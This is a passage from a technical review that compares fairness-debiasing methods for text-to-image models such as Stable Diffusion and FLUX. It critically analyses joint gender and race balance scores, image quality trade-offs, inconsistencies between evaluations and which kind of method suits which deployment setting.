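Chen and colleagues made the most useful comparison for joint balance, because they scored the combinations of gender and race directly. They tested Fair Diffusion, FairImagen and their own FairFlow, along with Weak Guidance, which adds attribute vectors to the encoded prompt, and BiasNeuron, which locates and updates neurons linked to bias.

The first three number columns give $F$, where 1 means equal group shares. "Change" is the joint score minus the average of the two single-attribute scores. Prompt match and quality are automatic scores for the joint correction, where higher is better.

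| Model | Method | Gender | Race | Both | Change | Prompt match | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | Unmodified | 0.084 | 0.164 | 0.135 | +0.01 | 0.712 | 0.735 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Fair Diffusion | 0.244 | 0.464 | 0.323 | −0.03 | 0.673 | 0.742 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Weak Guidance | 0.486 | 0.254 | 0.286 | −0.08 | 0.651 | 0.728 |
| FLUX.1-dev | FairImagen | 0.236 | 0.224 | 0.210 | −0.02 | 0.705 | 0.728 |
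| FLUX.1-dev | BiasNeuron | 0.276 | 0.245 | 0.222 | −0.04 | 0.707 | 0.738 |
| FLUX.1-dev | FairFlow | 0.600 | 0.489 | 0.556 | +0.01 | 0.687 | 0.710 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Unmodified | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 | +0.01 | 0.707 | 0.749 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Fair Diffusion | 0.648 | 0.468 | 0.452 | −0.11 | 0.560 | 0.504 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Weak Guidance | 0.300 | 0.174 | 0.508 | +0.27 | 0.688 | 0.739 |
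| Stable Diffusion 3 | FairImagen | 0.173 | 0.218 | 0.174 | −0.02 | 0.684 | 0.717 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | BiasNeuron | 0.128 | 0.160 | 0.124 | −0.02 | 0.710 | 0.737 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | FairFlow | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 | −0.13 | 0.679 | 0.670 |

FairFlow has by far the best joint score on FLUX.1-dev. On Stable Diffusion 3, Weak Guidance beats it on joint balance, prompt match and quality. Chen and colleagues still rank FairFlow first overall on Stable Diffusion 3 because they average over the three settings, and Weak Guidance did badly when it corrected one attribute at a time.

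Weak Guidance's joint score of 0.508 is odd. When the method corrected race alone, the race score stayed at 0.174. But images can't be close to balanced on the combinations of gender and race while being far from balanced on race. With four race labels, a joint score of 0.508 requires a race score of at least 0.43. Naming gender and race together must have changed race much more than naming race alone did, and the paper doesn't explain why. FLUX.1-dev showed no such jump, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

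The drop from single-attribute to joint correction is a poor measure of interference here. FairImagen and BiasNeuron lose only 0.02 on Stable Diffusion 3 because they corrected very little to begin with.

Another problem is that Chen and colleagues generated only six images per prompt. They probably scored each prompt separately, since a score of 0.084 on pooled images would mean that 96% of the people across 100 occupations had the same gender. With six images per prompt, independent draws from a perfectly balanced model would average 0.69 on gender, 0.60 on four races and 0.49 on the eight combinations. The combined score would be 0.16 below the average of the other two even with no interference between attributes, which is a larger drop than FairFlow's 0.13.

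The image scores are better evidence that correcting gender and race together reduces fidelity more than correcting either alone. On 200 captions unrelated to occupations, FairFlow's fidelity on Stable Diffusion 3, relative to the unmodified model, was 0.998 with the gender correction, 0.990 with the race correction and 0.943 with both. FairImagen's fidelity was 0.975 with both.

BiasNeuron, the only method in the table that changes weights, made the joint score on Stable Diffusion 3 slightly worse. This is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general, because Chen and colleagues did not include Shen and colleagues' method or any other that trains on group shares.

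### HoloFair: three attributes, no prompt methods

Chen, Zhou and colleagues compared methods on gender, age and race together, using their MGBI score, where higher is better. InterpretDiffusion is a steering method that learns directions in the network's internal state.

| Method | Kind | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | – | 0.655 | 0.521 |
| UCE | Weight editing | 0.651 | 0.577 |
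| Balancing Act | Batch guidance | 0.664 | 0.579 |
| InterpretDiffusion | Steering | 0.662 | – |
| EFA | Steering | 0.708 | – |
| Training on labelled faces | Fine-tuning | – | 0.619 |
| Fair-GRPO | Fine-tuning | 0.788 | 0.677 |

(The 0.619 seems to be an error, since the two components listed for that row give 0.597. The order stays the same.)

Fair-GRPO had the best balance scores on both models, but it had an advantage because its reward came from the same classifiers that produced the scores. Plain training on labelled faces also improved balance, but it lowered an automatic aesthetic score from 5.79 to 5.34, while Fair-GRPO lowered it only to 5.76.

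MGBI is calculated from marginal distributions, so this comparison can't show whether any method balanced combinations of attributes. Even the marginal results vary by attribute. On neutral prompts in Stable Diffusion 3.5, Fair-GRPO made gender almost perfectly even but scored only 0.625 on age, slightly below the 0.631 that a set split equally between two of the three age bands would get.

Results for some loaded words also got worse after Fair-GRPO. For "successful", the gender split in Stable Diffusion 3.5 went from 92–8 to 94–6, and age became less varied. For "aggressive", the gender split improved from more than 99% one gender to about 91%.

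### Debias Anything: comparing quality at equal fairness

A method that barely changes the images will usually keep their quality, so a fair test of quality compares methods that have reached the same balance. *Debias Anything* does this for its own method and Balancing Act on a generator of celebrity faces. It adjusts the strength of its guidance until the two methods have roughly equal distances from an even split, then compares FID, a measure of how far the images differ statistically from real photographs (lower is better):

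| Attribute | Distance, Balancing Act | Distance, Debias Anything | FID, Balancing Act | FID, Debias Anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.043 | 0.057 | 50.1 | 50.7 |
| Race | 0.182 | 0.159 | 52.0 | 54.2 |
| Glasses | 0.187 | 0.183 | 50.5 | 45.4 |

The two methods are about equally good on gender, Balancing Act is slightly better on race, and Debias Anything is clearly better on glasses. Adding a term that encourages variety lowered its FID to 48.7 for gender and 52.7 for race. Both methods are forms of batch guidance, and the generator takes no text, so the test can't be used to compare guidance with prompts or fine-tuning.

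Another comparison, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, covers more kinds of method but does not compare them at equal levels of fairness. It uses four occupations and takes most of the competitors' results from earlier papers. DiffLens edits internal features that it finds with labelled images. The first three columns give the distance from equal shares, so lower is better.

| Method | Gender | Age | Race | FID in the gender test |
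|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | 120.1 |
| Balancing Act | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 | 151.7 |
| InterpretDiffusion | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 | 129.4 |
| Fine-tuning (Shen and colleagues) | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 | 161.5 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | 112.8 |
| Debias Anything | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.195 | 113.8 |

No method is best on all three attributes. Fine-tuning nearly equalised gender but did not change age, and its FID is the same in every test. This is probably because all its results come from one model, which was trained only for gender and race.

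Debias Anything is the most even across attributes on average, but its gender balance varies widely between occupations. Women made up 51% of the doctors, 57% of the firefighters, 71% of the nurses and 77% of the receptionists. The paper attributes this to the model itself generating almost no male nurses or receptionists.

Every method in this table corrected each attribute without a joint target for all three, so the table doesn't show how correcting one attribute affects the others. The paper measures this spillover in one case, on a small face model, where strong guidance towards equal shares of people with and without glasses shifted the gender split from 57–43 to 74–26. It also reports that Balancing Act's batch mode failed to reach a combined target of dark-skinned women, so the target had to be set for each image.

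### Why the rankings disagree

PreciseDebias performs best in one comparison, FairFlow in another and Fair-GRPO in a third, partly because each comparison included a different set of methods. But results also differ between studies that tested the same method.

The same method can perform very differently in different tests, and InterpretDiffusion is the clearest example. *Debias Anything* reports that it almost removed the age imbalance of Stable Diffusion 1.5, but in Chen, Zhou and colleagues' test on the same model, its age score only went from 0.615 to 0.616. EFA brought gender close to even in its developers' tests, but in HoloFair it only moved the gender split from 75–25 to 71–29. FairImagen raised $F$ for gender on Stable Diffusion 3 to 0.56 in Fu and colleagues' test but only to 0.173 in Chen and colleagues' test, although both tests followed the same evaluation setup.

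Differences in prompts explain some of this. Before debiasing, Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a 75–25 gender split on HoloFair's neutral prompts, which describe a portrait of a person in varied styles and lighting. The average starting split for the four occupations in *Debias Anything* is about 90–10. A method trained on occupations therefore has more imbalance to correct on the occupation prompts, and their wording is closer to that of its training prompts.

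The tests also use different classifiers and categories. BiasIG and HoloFair count a 25-year-old as young, but *Debias Anything* uses "young" only for people up to 19 and puts a 25-year-old in its middle band. If a method turned middle-aged firefighters into men in their twenties, only BiasIG and HoloFair would record a change in age.

FairFlow, Fair-GRPO and Debias Anything each did best, or close to best, in the paper that introduced them. This needn't involve bad faith. Developers know which settings suit their own method, and they often run competitors at published settings that someone else chose for another model. FairFlow, for instance, used different steering strengths on FLUX.1-dev for gender, race and the two combined. A competitor that isn't adjusted in this way is at a disadvantage, especially when attributes are balanced jointly, because the range of usable settings then seems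 to be narrower.

BiasIG avoids this problem because its developers were not testing a method of their own, but its marginal score and population targets make it the least suitable of the four for judging joint balance.

### What has carried over from U-Nets to transformers

Most of the best joint results come from U-Nets. Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning was tested on eight groups, EFA on 16 and MIST on 24, all with early versions of Stable Diffusion. None of the four comparisons repeats these tests on a transformer.

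Of the three kinds of method, naming the group in the prompt has carried over best to other models. It worked for gender and race on Stable Diffusion 3, though three age bands remained difficult. ITI-GEN's learned tokens lost most of their effect on that model. Fair Diffusion still changed the mix of groups on Stable Diffusion 3 but damaged the images. On FLUX.1-dev, it preserved image quality but did less to balance gender.

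Chen, Zhou and colleagues found that many methods designed for U-Nets could not be moved directly to Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer. They did transfer UCE and Balancing Act, and each improved MGBI by about 11%. The same two methods had changed MGBI by about 1% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a U-Net model, so those results would not have predicted the gains on the newer model. Fair-GRPO improved MGBI by 20% on the U-Net and 30% on the transformer.

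EquiSteer has the strongest transfer result among steering methods, covering four attributes on SANA, a transformer that keeps separate cross-attention layers. RespoDiff repeats only its gender correction, on a small version of FLUX.

### Matching the method to the setting

Steering suits a company that runs an open model and wants to offer different targets to different users, because the vectors stay the same and only the frequency of each group changes. The best case for joint balance is FairFlow on FLUX.1-dev, which balances two attributes with almost no delay. Batch guidance fits the narrower case of a service that makes many images from one prompt, such as a stock photo collection.

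Fine-tuning suits a fixed target and a large volume of images, because the model is trained only once. It also suits developers who release the weights, since users get the correction without running extra code. The best example is Shen and colleagues' joint model for eight groups. Fair-GRPO provides the best evidence on a transformer, but it covers only marginal shares. Weight editing needs less training and suits a short list of problem occupations better than arbitrary prompts.

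When users can reach a closed model only through prompts, the main method left is to choose a group at random, write it into the prompt and check the pictures. Learned tokens, FairImagen and Weak Guidance all need access to the encoded text, and negative prompts work only if the service offers them. This restriction matters less because the remaining method is also the one that handled 16 groups on an open model. However, all four comparisons used open models, so they don't show how faithfully a commercial service follows such prompts, particularly if it rewrites them first.

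Luo and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a closed loop in which measured bias guides the next revision of the prompts. A user of a closed model could run this loop because it needs only prompts and images. But if it used BiasIG's own score as the signal, it would stop once gender, race and age each matched their targets, even if some combinations of the three never appeared. Counting the combinations would fix that but require many more images per round.
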